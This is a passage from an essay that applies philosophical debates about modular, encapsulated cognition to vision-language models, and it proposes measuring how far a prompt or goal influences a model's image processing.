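An argument by the psychologists David Pietraszewski and Annie Wertz, if applied to AI, would make much of this exercise a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that encapsulation means independence from a central agency, so without one the term has no meaning and only functional specialisation, a different property, remains. A vision-language model has no obvious central agency, because the same backbone layers process the picture, hold the facts and produce the answer.

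I don't think this objection defeats encapsulation, understood as a limit on the flow of information. A causal mask prevents a question from affecting how the model processes an earlier picture, and a tester can confirm this exactly without deciding whether the model is an agent. The objection does count against careless wording. "Belief" and "goal" are convenient names for patterns in the weights and text in the prompt, so a verdict should state which of these the tester varied.

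Deciding where to draw a system's boundary is a more serious problem, which Burnston and Cohen describe as a dilemma. If we fix the boundary before studying the system, almost any exchange of information will cross it and refute modularity. If we draw it afterward, around all the exchanges we find, every system is a module. For example, Meta's TIE encoder receives the user's question, so it fails if its proper input is pixels alone but passes if a developer declares that the question is part of that input.

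Burnston and Cohen's solution is to ask whether we can delimit the range of things a process is sensitive to. An encoder that receives only pixels passes this test, and so would one that also received one of ten fixed task codes, since we could list them all. TIE fails because a user can ask about anything. Image tokens fail for the same reason when free text comes before them. Burnston and Cohen add that an unlimited range doesn't show that any particular piece of information has an effect, so the tester still needs experiments.

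The philosopher Peter Carruthers uses a weaker standard, which is too easy to meet. He counts a system as encapsulated in a wide sense if there is at least some outside information that it can't use. Under a causal mask, image tokens can't use anything that comes after them, so they would meet this standard even if they could use a thousand words of instructions placed before the image.

### Grading isolation by source, place and size

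Reporting how isolated a model is from each influence, and at which stage, is more useful than giving it a single pass or fail. The influence might come from the question, the system text, the backbone's stored knowledge or the captions used in training. The stage might be the encoder's output, the image tokens at a given layer or only the answer. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder, for example, is completely isolated from the question but not at all isolated from its training captions, and a single result would leave out one of these facts.

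A natural way to measure a goal's influence is to compare it with the effect of a real change in the picture. Suppose a blue strawberry's tokens score 0.10 for red after a neutral request and 0.16 after a request for ripe fruit, while a red strawberry's tokens score 1.30 after the neutral request. The goal raises the score by 0.06 and recolouring the fruit raises it by 1.20, so the goal's influence is 5% of the effect of recolouring.

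The tester should repeat this with blurred pictures. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy expects beliefs to affect human perception only when the input is noisy or uncertain, and a goal might likewise affect a model only when the strawberry is out of focus. If so, a figure of 5% from studio photographs would be little help in predicting the figure for a robot's camera at dusk.

Treating isolation as a matter of degree risks making the term meaningless, because every system then counts as isolated to some degree. It helps to distinguish a missing connection from a weak measured influence. No prompt can influence perception if the architecture has no connection between them. If a connection exists but the measured influence is small, the result covers only the prompts and images tested, and a different prompt might have a much larger effect.
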